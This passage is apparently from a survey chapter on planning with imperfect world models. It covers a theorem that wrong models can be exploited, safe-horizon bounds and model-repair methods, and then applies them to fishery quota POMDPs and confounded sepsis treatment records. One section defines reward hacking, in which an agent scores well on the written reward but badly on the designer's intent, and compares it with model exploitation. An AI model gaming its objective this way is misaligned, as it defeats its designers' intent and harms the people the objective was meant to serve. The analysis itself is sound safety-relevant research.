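The proof starts from the fact that a policy's value solves a system of linear equations, so that value is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. If two functions of this kind agree on a small region of policies, they agree everywhere.

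At any policy in the patch, the true value and the modelled value each have a gradient, which is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises that value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises its true value and lowers its modelled value. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

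A reversal is avoided only if the gradients point in the same direction throughout the patch. This agreement then extends to all policies by rigidity, so the modelled value rises whenever the true value rises. The two rankings are therefore identical and the models are equivalent, a case the theorem excludes.

The theorem doesn't determine how large a reversal will be or whether an agent will act on it. Among policies whose true values are within 0.1 of the optimum, for example, choosing the wrong one can reduce the true value by at most 0.1. In the paper's three-state example, where the highest possible value is 10, the largest reversals under two wrong models were 0.66 and 4.35. The model with the smaller reversal had the larger errors in its transition probabilities, so here too the loss isn't proportional to the model error.

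### The difference from reward hacking

This definition of model exploitation follows the form of one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward function as written but badly on what its designer wanted. Reward hacking involves two reward functions in one environment, whereas model exploitation involves one reward function and two transition functions. A designer who writes down a perfect welfare objective therefore prevents reward hacking but not model exploitation.

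The theorem covers both, because in each case two value functions rank a pair of policies in opposite ways. However, the mathematics is harder for models, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities from each state also have to be non-negative and add up to one, whereas rewards can be any numbers.

The two problems also differ when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that a designer can then always find a reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one but never reverses the order of any two. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that their proof needs.) There is no such guarantee for models.

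The counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy takes the rewarded action in both states, one takes it in neither, and one takes it in only one state. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the first policy ranks highest, the second lowest and the third in between. Every model therefore ranks the policies correctly, so no model can be safe while ranking them differently. This failure of the guarantee is harmless. Whether a general rule exists for finite lists of policies is an open question.

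Every case of exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by constructing a second reward function favouring whichever policy scores higher under the wrong model, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose one reward function gives reward for action 1 and another for action 2, regardless of the state. They rank policies in opposite ways, but no error about transitions could matter, because the state has no effect on either reward.

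### How far ahead a wrong model can be safe

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its value in the true environment. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions, and let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, the original lemma gives

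difference in value ≤ δh(h − 1)

The simulation lemma's bound on value error grows roughly with the square of the horizon. At long horizons it exceeds the highest value any policy could have, which makes it useless. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this to the standard proof, which lets the model misplace a new share δ of the probability at every step, even after all of it has been misplaced.

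Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the model and the environment still agree. At each step, at least a fraction 1 − δ of this share survives, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ is left after t steps. With δ = 0.01, half is left after 69 steps. The resulting bound is

difference in value ≤ δh(h − 1) / (1 + δ(h − 1))

No smaller bound can hold in general. For δ = 0.01 the two versions compare as follows.

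| Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

These figures are for a single policy evaluated in two environments. An agent that picks the best policy in its model can lose up to twice as much, because the model may underestimate the value of the truly best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one, each by the full amount. The agent here sees the state, so this limit covers only the loss from a wrong model.

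*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses Lobel and Parr's result to work out when large reversals are impossible. It calls two models ε-exploitable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite ways, each by a margin of more than ε. This can't happen if the effective horizon is no longer than the safe horizon

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent can earn at most 1 in one step, so setting ε to this maximum reduces the formula to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.001 allows about 33. Reducing the error tenfold therefore extends the allowed horizon only about threefold. An effective horizon of 100 steps requires an error of about 0.0001.

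A simple environment shows that the formula can't be improved. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step while it stays in a good state. Action A always keeps it there, while action B has a 1% chance per step of making it leave forever. The agent's model swaps the effects of A and B, so the agent always chooses B.

With an effective horizon of 11, A is worth 11 and B is worth 10, so the agent loses 1 by mistakenly choosing B. With an effective horizon of 100, A is worth 100 and B about 50, so the same mistake loses it about half of the value it could have had. In both cases, every probability in the agent's model is within 0.01 of the true value.

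The guarantee is weaker than the name "safe horizon" suggests. It rules out only pairs of policies that the model and the environment rank in opposite orders, both by a large margin. The model could rate the wrong policy 0.1 higher while the true loss from choosing it was more than 1. Under the bound on planning loss, an agent at the safe horizon for ε = 1 might still lose up to 2.

However, the formula is often too pessimistic, because δ is set by the worst-modelled action across all states, including those that no sensible policy visits. For the two wrong models in the three-state example, the formula gives maximum reversals of 8.8 and 8.5, while the actual reversals are 0.66 and 4.35.

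A designer could stay within the safe horizon by lowering the discount factor γ, but that changes the objective. If people will live with the results for 100 steps, an agent with an effective horizon of 11 gives too little weight to most of what happens to them. The alternative is to make the model more accurate, which raises the question of how accurate it must be. Anyone designing a planner to maximise social welfare faces the same question.

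These theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves partial observability to future work. One could treat beliefs as states, as in the first section. Errors in the observation function would then count as errors in the transitions between beliefs, so the theory would cover cases like the water test. But even two hidden states give infinitely many possible beliefs, and the proofs cover only finitely many states. The bound by Demirci and colleagues does apply to partial observability, and it also contains the square of the effective horizon.

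### Repairing the model

A common defence is pessimism, or penalising policies that enter situations where the model is uncertain. This makes policies less likely to exploit the model's errors, but it also keeps the agent away from good policies that lie outside its data. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the same trade-off for systems that filter imagined experience before training on it. A stricter filter keeps out more of the states that the model can't predict, but it also throws away more useful experience.

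Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to correct the model itself, without collecting more data from the environment. Their idea is that people who could not demonstrate the right behaviour can still see that an imagined agent has passed through a wall. A person compares two imagined runs and says which is more realistic. Training then adjusts the model so that it assigns a higher probability to the preferred run:

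Pr(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁))

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the two runs, given the actions taken.

When a person compares imagined runs, their choice can depend on the question they are asked. Suppose one agent reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and another takes seven steps to go around it. If asked which agent did the task better, the person might choose the first, which would reinforce the agent's exploitation of the model's error. If asked which run was more realistic, they would choose the second.

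Each comparison carries little information, so this approach needs many of them. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to become about as accurate as one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW reduces the number needed by asking mainly about situations where several copies of the model disagree. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on models of mazes, with 1,600 comparisons each. The table shows the percentage of transitions the models predicted correctly.

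| Maze size | Before repair | Comparisons chosen at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, but randomly chosen comparisons made it worse because it became less accurate on transitions it had previously predicted correctly.

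The evidence that this reduces exploitation is indirect. The answers came from a program that knew the true transitions rather than from people, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy of the models rather than the success of policies trained in them. In a maze without randomness, a single completely wrong transition makes δ equal to 1, which limits the safe horizon for ε = 1 to two steps. The repaired models still contained such transitions, so it matters whether a policy would find and use them.

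People would also miss some kinds of error. The mistaken model in the water-supply example was wrong only about how often unsafe water passes the test, so any single imagined run from it would look realistic.

*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on real transitions to detect predicted states that couldn't plausibly follow the current one. In one maze, a model's imagined agent had drifted by step 17 into an area that the real agent never visited, although each imagined state looked ordinary. The detector can distinguish an impossible prediction from a correct one up to 80% of the time. It can also move a suspicious prediction towards a plausible state, which reduces errors over a single step, but it can't correct the part of the error that leads from one plausible state to another.

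### A planner that looks only a few steps ahead

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner that relies on its model only over short stretches. The planner simulates five action sequences, each three steps long, and improves each with one gradient step on its predicted return. It then carries out the first action of the best sequence and replans from the new observation. It also subtracts a penalty when several value estimates disagree.

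Across 24 simulated control tasks, the agent's mean score was 20.5% higher with the planner than with a standard one. These scores come from the tasks themselves, not from the model's predictions, so the planner could not have raised them by exploiting the model. However, the standard planner scored higher with an agent whose learned policy was weaker.

The penalty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the good results. When Spieler and Behnke removed it from a trained agent, scores fell slightly on three tasks, for example from 596 to 583 on Acrobot Swingup, where a two-jointed arm has to swing itself upright. On a fourth task, pressing a button, the success rate rose from 67% to 100%. The penalty mattered more when training also used the planner.

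The limited search may matter more. The new planner consults its model 15 times at each step, compared with 9,216 times for the standard planner. A planner that searches less has fewer chances to come across the model's mistakes. Spieler and Behnke also found that looking further ahead or optimising for longer made performance worse in some environments, and they suggest that model inaccuracies may be the cause.

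The planner looks three steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of all the reward that comes after the third step, so its objective remains long-term. This avoids the distortion of lowering γ to shorten the effective horizon, but it makes the agent depend on its value estimates, which can be badly wrong, as they were in Gözel's problem.

### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour must contain an accurate model of its environment. Such an agent therefore can't avoid having a world model, even though the exploitation theorem might suggest that it would do better without one.

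The proof uses the bets described in the first section, in which the agent's opening move reveals whether it expects a transition to happen more or less than k times in n attempts. Real agents sometimes choose badly, so Richens and colleagues allow for a shortfall f. On every goal that combines up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − f times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability p is then at most

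√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

For p = 0.3 and n = 101, a perfect agent reveals p to within 0.065. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals p to within 0.20 when n = 101 and to within 0.02 when n = 10,001. Achieving even a tenth of the best possible success rate on long goals therefore requires an accurate model.

Rare events are an exception. If p = 0.001 and n = 101, the permitted error is about 0.0045, more than four times p. The agent could be competent in this sense and still behave as if the event never happened. This is a serious gap for a welfare objective, because a rare event may do the most harm.

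The theorem is compatible with the result on exploitation because an accurate model can still have errors. If every action has two possible outcomes, perfect performance on goals with n = 101 guarantees that the recovered model has a δ of about 0.07 or less. The safe horizon for such a model at ε = 1 is less than five steps.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the recovery procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The average error of the recovered model still shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest.

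An agent needs a model for goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is competent only at goals about the next state, its behaviour gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the state and doesn't randomise. Cifuentes removes both assumptions. If the agent may randomise, f must be below one half, because an agent that chose its opening move by tossing a coin would always achieve at least half of the best success rate while revealing nothing about p. Under this condition, the agent must favour the better bet whenever one is clearly better, and the point at which its preference switches still gives an estimate of p.

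Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets can work for agents that don't randomise. The agent chooses between seeing a transition with probability p happen r times in a row and seeing it fail to happen s times in a row. The first has probability pʳ and the second (1 − p)ˢ, so the choice shows which is larger. If p = 0.3 and s = 100, a perfect agent prefers the first bet up to r = 29 and the second from r = 30, which places p between about 0.297 and 0.302.

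This is much more precise than the earlier method, but it requires the agent to choose correctly between two bets that are both almost certain to fail. At the point where the agent switches from one bet to the other, each has less than one chance in a quadrillion of succeeding, and no ordinary training would teach an agent to choose correctly at those odds.

The extension to partial observability holds even if all states look exactly alike, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent that moves at random will eventually try the relevant action in the relevant state, and will do so repeatedly, without knowing when. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever the agent sees, so the agent can achieve its goal without ever finding out. Moving at random is therefore an optimal way to pursue either bet, and the only real decision is the opening move, which depends on p.

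The result changes if the goals refer to observations. When all states look alike, the agent's actions do not affect what it observes, so every policy achieves such goals equally well. This is true whatever the transition probabilities are, so none of them can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. Which probabilities can be recovered in less extreme cases is an open question.

Even for goals about true states, the theorem establishes only what a competent agent must have learned, not that an agent could learn it from its observations. If all states look alike, an agent can't learn p from observations alone and would need other information, such as feedback about whether it achieved its goals.

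The proof also depends on the agent having unlimited time. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, since moving at random would no longer be optimal. Most reinforcement learning uses a discount factor below 1, which makes slow success count for less.

An agent that has learned to exploit a bad model, like the Doom controller at low temperatures, isn't competent in the real environment, so these theorems don't guarantee that it contains an accurate model of that environment. Richens and colleagues consider a variant for agents that perform well by the standards of their own model. The same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes, so a designer could check the recovered model against real data before relying on the agent.

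All these recovery results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover environments where some losses are permanent, such as a fishery whose stock can collapse.

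## Setting catch quotas for a fish stock measured with error

Each year, a fishery manager sets a catch quota for a stock that nobody can count. If the quota is too small, the uncaught fish are still there next year, but if it is far too large, the stock may be lost permanently.

Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, treat setting catch quotas as a POMDP. They show that a quota rule that is optimal when the manager can see the stock can destroy the fishery when the manager has only an estimate.

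### The manager's problem

The hidden state is the size of the stock, x. In year t the manager receives an estimate y and sets a quota h, and the s fish that remain then breed:

yₜ = ξₜxₜ

sₜ = xₜ − hₜ

xₜ₊₁ = εₜ[ sₜ + r sₜ(1 − sₜ/K) ]

K is the carrying capacity, the stock size at which growth stops, and r is the growth rate. The measurement error ξ and the growth factor ε are random, with a mean of 1 and standard deviations σₘ and σ_g. (The paper prints the growth equation without the first sₜ, the surviving fish. Its other results need that term, and without it a stock with the paper's r of 0.75 would die out even if nobody fished.)

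The stock grows fastest, by rK/4 a year, when s is K/2. If K is 100 and r is 0.75, a manager who always leaves 50 can catch 18.75 each year forever. This catch is known in fisheries law as the maximum sustainable yield.

The objective is to maximise the discounted total catch:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ min(hₜ, xₜ) ]

The minimum is there because boats can't catch more fish than exist. Memarzadeh and Boettiger set γ to 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 years. The objective is a crude measure of welfare because it values every fish equally and ignores the cost of fishing and who gets the catch. Memarzadeh and Boettiger chose it for easy comparison with the maximum sustainable yield, and point out that a more realistic objective would discourage very large catches.

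### Why random growth leaves the target alone

If the manager knows the size of the stock and growth is predictable, the best policy is constant escapement, as Clark showed in 1973. The manager picks a target number of fish, S, to leave uncaught. The boats catch any excess above S, and the fishery closes when the stock is below S.

Reed proved in 1979 that, under quite general conditions, random growth does not change the target. One might expect an uncertain future to call for leaving more fish as a reserve, but a short calculation shows why it doesn't in this model. The catch in year t is xₜ − sₜ, so leaving s fish costs s now and adds to the stock next year. Its contribution to the expected total is

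γ[ s + r s(1 − s/K) ] − s

The growth factor ε has a mean of 1, so it drops out of the expectation however much it varies. The best target s is K/2 without discounting and about 0.465K with γ = 0.95 and r = 0.75. The calculation assumes that the stock nearly always grows back above the target and that the manager can choose s exactly.

A manager who sees only an estimate of the stock can't choose s exactly. If the target is to leave 50 fish and the estimate is 20 too high, the quota under constant escapement is also 20 too high, and only 30 fish are left.

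### The case for larger quotas, and a reading of 75

Clark and Kirkwood tried to add measurement error to the theory in 1986 and concluded that more uncertainty could justify larger quotas. They couldn't solve the full problem, so they assumed that the manager learns exactly how many fish are left at the end of each season. This assumption removes most of the measurement error, because uncertainty can't build up from one year to the next. Sethi and colleagues largely confirmed the conclusion in 2005, using a different simplification. Both groups found the conclusion counterintuitive but defended it. Memarzadeh and Boettiger know of no fishery that has followed this advice, and they consider that fortunate.

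In their counterexample, stock sizes are percentages of K and the target is 50. Over four years the manager's readings are 51, 54, 49 and 51, so constant escapement sets quotas of 1, 4, 0 and 1. The next reading is 75, and the quota jumps to 25. That quota would be right if the reading were exact, but it is probably too high given the four earlier readings near 50.

Suppose that growth has just replaced each year's small catch, so that the stock has stayed level, and that all five readings are equally reliable. The best estimate is then their average, 56. A quota of 6 would leave 50 fish, whereas a quota of 25 would leave 31. (This fits a slow-growing stock. With r = 0.75, a stock of 50 would grow to almost 69 in a year without fishing, and a reading of 75 would be much less suspicious.)

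A manager who keeps a belief about the stock and updates it by Bayes' rule automatically takes old readings into account, but computing the best quota for every possible belief is difficult. Earlier POMDPs in ecology were mostly tiny. For example, one model of the Sumatran tiger, listed in *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* (Williams and Brown, 2022), has two states, extant and extinct. Memarzadeh and Boettiger used SARSOP, a planning algorithm from robotics that can handle hundreds of states. It computes a policy from given growth and measurement equations, so nothing in this study learns by trial and error.

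The planner sets its quota from its prior belief and the latest reading. With a prior centred on a quarter of K, it allows fishing only at higher readings than constant escapement does, and its quota is always lower. With a prior centred on three quarters of K, its quota is the same or higher. If the reading roughly matches the belief, the quota is about the same as under constant escapement or slightly lower.

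So measurement error justifies a larger quota only when past readings suggest that the latest one is too low.

### Simulated fisheries

Memarzadeh and Boettiger compared the planner with constant escapement and with a more cautious rule modelled on American practice. The cautious rule sets the harvest rate at 80% of the rate that would give the maximum sustainable yield, or 30% of the estimated stock when r is 0.75. Unlike constant escapement, it allows some fishing even when the stock is low.

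They ran 100 simulations of each strategy at three levels of measurement error, with K = 1, r = 0.75 and σ_g = 0.15.

| | Constant escapement | 80% rule | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stock, no measurement error | Near K/2 | Well below K/2 | Near K/2 |
| Average stock, σₘ = 0.15 | Lowest of the three | Further below K/2 | Near K/2 |
| Value, no measurement error | Optimal | Lower | About optimal |
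| Value, σₘ = 0.15 | Lowest of the three | Little changed | Little changed |

At the highest level of error, many of the runs under constant escapement ended in extinction, though Memarzadeh and Boettiger give no exact rate. They explain that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, but that several overestimates eventually occur in a row and reduce the stock to a level where it can die out. Constant escapement is especially vulnerable when the stock is large, because it removes the whole apparent excess at once.

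The planner kept more fish in the sea and caught more in the long run. Its value with poor measurements was about the same as the best possible value with perfect ones, so the loss from missing information, as defined in the first section, was close to zero. Nearly all of constant escapement's loss came from its wrong model, which assumes that measurements have no error.

As measurement error increased, the 80% rule's risk of causing a collapse of the stock rose, but its value hardly changed, because these collapses tend to come late and the objective discounts later catches. At γ = 0.95, a catch 50 years from now counts for less than 8% of the same catch today. People who depend on the fishery in 50 years would probably weigh its collapse differently, and a planner with this objective would not take that into account.

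Memarzadeh and Boettiger say their range of measurement errors is probably conservative, because the average error was about 36% in one analysis of real stock assessments. But they define the error in two ways. The equation above makes it proportional to the stock, while their formal statement of the POMDP gives it a fixed size. If the size is fixed, an error of 0.15 is 30% of a stock at K/2, so the simulations would be closer to real conditions than they suggest. The formal statement also gives the randomness in growth a fixed size, so one bad year can wipe out a small stock.

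The planner had another advantage that no real manager has. Its model of the fishery was exactly right, including the size of the errors.

### Hake and plaice

Memarzadeh and Boettiger also fitted the growth model to records of two real stocks, Argentine hake and European plaice. For each year, they calculated the quota each strategy would have recommended if the planner assumed a measurement error of 10%. The historical catch was almost always higher than all three recommended quotas.

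As the hake declined, both the planner and constant escapement would have closed the fishery quickly, while the 80% rule would only have reduced the catch. When the estimated stock recovered slightly in 1995, constant escapement would have resumed fishing at once, but the planner would have responded more cautiously. For the more volatile plaice stock, constant escapement would have doubled the catch in the mid-1980s, while the planner would have raised it only to about the level of the 80% rule.

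These comparisons show how the strategies differ on real data, but they do not show that any of them would have saved the hake. A lower quota in one year would have changed the stock in every later year, and the historical record covers only how the stock changed under the catches actually taken.

### Overconfidence and excess caution

A real manager doesn't know the size of the measurement error either. Memarzadeh and Boettiger therefore tested a planner that assumed an error of 0.15 when the measurements were in fact perfect. Average stocks were almost the same as under constant escapement, which is optimal when measurements are perfect. Constant escapement makes the opposite mistake when the error is 0.15, because it assumes perfect measurements, and it led to low returns and many extinctions. An earlier preprint, *Measurement uncertainty matters* (Memarzadeh and Boettiger, 2016), likewise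 found that a manager who overestimates the error can avoid collapse and still get nearly optimal returns.

The fishery has the same asymmetry as the water-supply example, here because the stock can go extinct. Small errors in either direction reduce growth by about the same amount. With K = 100 and r = 0.75, the stock grows by 18 whether the manager leaves 40 or 60, compared with 18.75 at the target of 50. Growth is zero whether the manager leaves 100 or none, but after leaving 100 the manager can catch the excess next year, whereas leaving none ends the fishery.

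An overly cautious planner still tracks the stock fairly well because growth is unpredictable, so the planner can't rely on its own forecast and has to give weight to new readings. If the growth and measurement errors both have a fixed standard deviation of 0.15, a Kalman filter near the target moves its estimate about 62% of the way towards each new reading. A planner that wrongly assumes this much measurement error will therefore lag behind the true stock, but not by much. If growth were very steady, the same mistake would make the estimate adjust more slowly.

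The evidence for the asymmetry is fairly narrow because it comes from one growth model and from extreme cases where either the true or the assumed error is zero. It also concerns a planner that overestimates the error, not a manager who always catches less. The 80% rule always catches less than the rule it is based on, yet it had a lower value than the planner at every level of error.

### Rebuilding 109 stocks

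In *Rebuilding global fisheries under uncertainty* (2019), Memarzadeh, Britten and colleagues applied the method to 109 well-sampled stocks from all the oceans. They estimated growth and mortality for each stock from historical data, then projected the stocks to mid-century under different management strategies. Current practices led to 55% recovery on average and the planner to 85%, a difference of about 33 stocks.

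Britten told Hill, in *Artificial Intelligence Helps Manage Global Fisheries*, that most of the improvement came from avoiding collapses. Projections that assume perfect measurement may therefore be too optimistic about how many fisheries will recover under current practices. Recent analyses had found that assessed stocks have, on average, reached their targets, but Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) separately argue, in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain*, that this result depends on how one averages over stocks that differ greatly.

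*Model-based offline reinforcement learning for sustainable fishery management* (Ju, Kurniawati and colleagues, 2023) points out that the 85% figure has a weakness, because the 2019 study evaluated its policies in the same models it had estimated from the data. If those models are wrong, the projections are wrong too, and some of the policies' apparent success may be model exploitation.

Ju and colleagues tested for this by simulating a fishery, learning a model from its records, planning in that model, and measuring how the resulting policy performed in the original simulation. The records contain only each year's fishing effort, such as the number of days boats spent at sea, and the catch, which is proportional to effort times stock. Only the model is learned. A planning algorithm computes the policy, although the paper's title describes the method as reinforcement learning.

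In *MOOR*, a preliminary version from 2021, Ju and colleagues used 50 years of noise-free records and tried three growth rates. For two of them, the learned model was almost exact and the policy did as well as one planned with the true model. For the third, the learned model's values for the stock and the carrying capacity were about 10% too high, and its value for the ease of catching fish was about 10% too low. These errors nearly cancel out in the predicted catch, so they were hard to detect from the records. The policy still had a value of 33,667, only 3.4% below the 34,860 achieved by planning with the true model.

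The 2023 study made the task harder with random growth, missing years and a growth equation of the wrong form. With all of these at once, the policies could still reach 85% of the optimal value if the noise was moderate and past fishing effort had varied enough. The policies were often poor when growth was random and effort had varied little. Records of nearly constant effort contain little information about how the stock responds to more or less fishing, so quite different models fit them equally well. Many real fisheries may have records like this, and better planning wouldn't help them.

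### Harvest rules learned by trial and error

A planner needs a model simple enough to solve, and dividing a fish stock into 20 age groups creates far too many possible states for a standard planning algorithm. Tracking only total weight causes state aliasing, because the same weight could be many small fish or a few large ones. The difference matters because young fish have more growing left to do than old ones.

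Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, first released in December 2024, therefore trained neural networks to set the catch. These are learned policies. Each network practised for six million simulated years with proximal policy optimisation, the same algorithm that Gözel used. (Some other recent work avoids the measurement problem: the fishery benchmark in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lets the agent see the stock exactly.)

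The simulated fish are walleye, a freshwater species that anglers catch in the lakes of Alberta. Few young fish join the stock in a typical year, but each year has a 2.5% chance of producing a year class 10 to 30 times the usual size. A survey estimates the total weight of the fish, and may also estimate their mean weight, each with an error of 10%. The network then chooses what share of the stock to catch.

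Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared three objectives. The first is the total catch. The second raises each year's catch to the power 0.6 before summing, which favours steady catches over occasional large ones. The third, the trophy objective, counts only fish more than ten years old. As baselines, they tested a constant catch rate and a precautionary rule recommended by the Canadian government, which reduces fishing when the stock is low and stops it when very low. They also searched for the rule's best settings. The table gives average scores over 500 simulations of 1,000 years each.

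| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237.3 | 400.6 | 96.4 |
| Precautionary rule, default settings | 228.6 | 364.6 | 91.3 |
| Precautionary rule, optimised settings | 252.8 | 401.7 | 88.5 |
| Network, total weight only | 250.3 | 402.4 | 92.7 |
| Network, total and mean weight | 249.5 | 391.3 | 126.9 |

Using the mean weight helped a lot with trophy fish, where the network scored about 30% higher than any other policy. When a huge year class arrives, the mean weight drops. The network waits until those fish are large, then catches up to about three quarters of the stock in a short burst. A policy that uses only total weight can't time this well.

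Mean weight didn't help at all with the other two objectives. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues had expected it to help with every objective, because the age of the fish affects how the stock will develop. How much an agent loses by not observing something therefore depends on its objective as well as on the environment. Someone designing a fish survey needs to know what the catch is meant to achieve before deciding what to measure.

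On total catch, the precautionary rule with optimised settings did slightly better than either trained network, and its three numbers are much easier for a manager to check. The default settings did about 10% worse than the optimised ones on both total catch and steady catch. The rule optimised for total catch takes up to 63% of the stock when fish are plentiful, while the default never takes more than 13%. A fixed limit that is too cautious can therefore noticeably reduce the catch.

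Some of the networks also failed to learn policies that were available to them. The network given both readings could have learned to ignore mean weight, but on steady catch it scored 391.3, while the network given only total weight scored 402.4. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues attribute this to noise in the mean-weight readings, and suggest averaging them over several years or training a larger network for longer. On trophy fish, the network given only total weight did worse than a constant rate, which it could have learned to apply. Each average covers 500 simulations, so these gaps are too large to be chance. Gözel's agents similarly failed to make use of 32 past readings.

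These networks trained on noisy readings, so their rules can allow for a typical error. But they have no memory, so they cannot detect that a reading of 75 is suspicious after four readings near 50. The study did not compare them with a belief-based planner, so it is unclear how much remembering past surveys would help. It also trained and tested the networks in the same simulated lakes. A policy that had learned to wait for huge year classes could do poorly in a real lake where they were rarer than 2.5%.

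## Treatment policies learned from incomplete hospital records

The networks that learned harvest rules could practise for millions of years in simulation, where overfishing does no real harm. An agent that learns to treat critically ill patients can't experiment on them like this, so it usually learns from hospital records. These contain what the doctors did and what happened next, but only part of what the doctors saw when they made their decisions.

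Much of this research concerns sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ dysfunction. Besides antibiotics, doctors give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by constricting blood vessels. The best dose and timing of each are still uncertain. The agent's objective is usually the patient's survival, one of the simplest welfare objectives.

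### How a helpful drug can look harmful

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and half have a severe form, and that the records don't show which. A drug raises the chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.90 in mild cases and from 0.40 to 0.50 in severe ones. Doctors can tell the two forms apart at the bedside, and they give the drug to 10% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones.

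Nine out of ten treated patients are therefore severe cases, so their survival rate is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.54. Nine out of ten untreated patients are mild cases, so their survival rate is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.76. The drug improves survival in both mild and severe cases, yet in the records treated patients died almost twice as often as untreated patients.

This is confounding. A factor that the agent can't see, here severity, influences both the treatment and the outcome, so comparing treated and untreated patients mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of being sicker. An agent that attributes the whole difference in survival to the drug will withhold it from everyone. Survival will then be 0.60, below the 0.65 that the doctors achieved and the 0.70 that treating everyone would give.

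The loss from missing information, as defined in the first section, is zero in this example. An agent that could see severity would treat everyone, and so would an agent that couldn't see it but knew what the drug does. The whole loss of 0.10 comes from a wrong model. The agent learns that wrong model because severity is hidden, even though it wouldn't need to know severity when choosing a treatment.

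More records of the same kind would make the estimate of the drug's effect more precise but wouldn't remove its bias. With 1,000 patients, half of them treated, the standard error is about 0.03, and with a million it is about 0.001. But the estimate settles at −0.22, while the true effect is +0.10. A randomised trial would give an estimate centred on the true effect, because assigning the drug by chance makes the two groups about equally sick. With 1,000 patients in each group, the standard error would be about 0.02.

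If the records did contain each patient's severity, the agent could compare treated and untreated patients separately for mild and severe cases, and find the correct effect in each group. A rough measure of severity is much less useful. Suppose the records include a score that classifies 80% of patients correctly, while the doctors still act on the true severity. Among patients with a high score, survival is 0.51 with the drug and 0.68 without it. Among those with a low score, it is 0.62 with the drug and 0.79 without it. The drug still appears to lower survival by about 0.17 in both groups. It would look beneficial only if the score were right for more than 96% of patients.

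### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from records, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built their agent from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

The data covered up to 72 hours of each patient's stay in four-hour steps, with 48 variables for each step, including vital signs, laboratory results and earlier illnesses. A clustering algorithm grouped these data into 750 states. Each action combined one of five doses of fluid with one of five doses of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The reward came at the end and was +100 if the patient was still alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99, so late deaths counted almost as much as early ones.

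Komorowski and colleagues built the world model by counting how often each action had led from one state to another, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. A planning algorithm then found the best policy in this model. They did this 500 times, each time with a different random selection of the data, and kept the policy that scored best on a cautious estimate of its value in patients left out of training.

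They recognised that the data only partially represent a patient's true condition, so the problem could be treated as a POMDP, but they approximated it with an ordinary MDP. This causes state aliasing, in which the model treats all patients in a cluster as being in the same state, even though a doctor at the bedside might see that one was much sicker than the others.

The team then tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using survival to discharge as the outcome. They estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. The agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice. Mortality was lowest among the patients whose doses happened to match the agent's recommendations.

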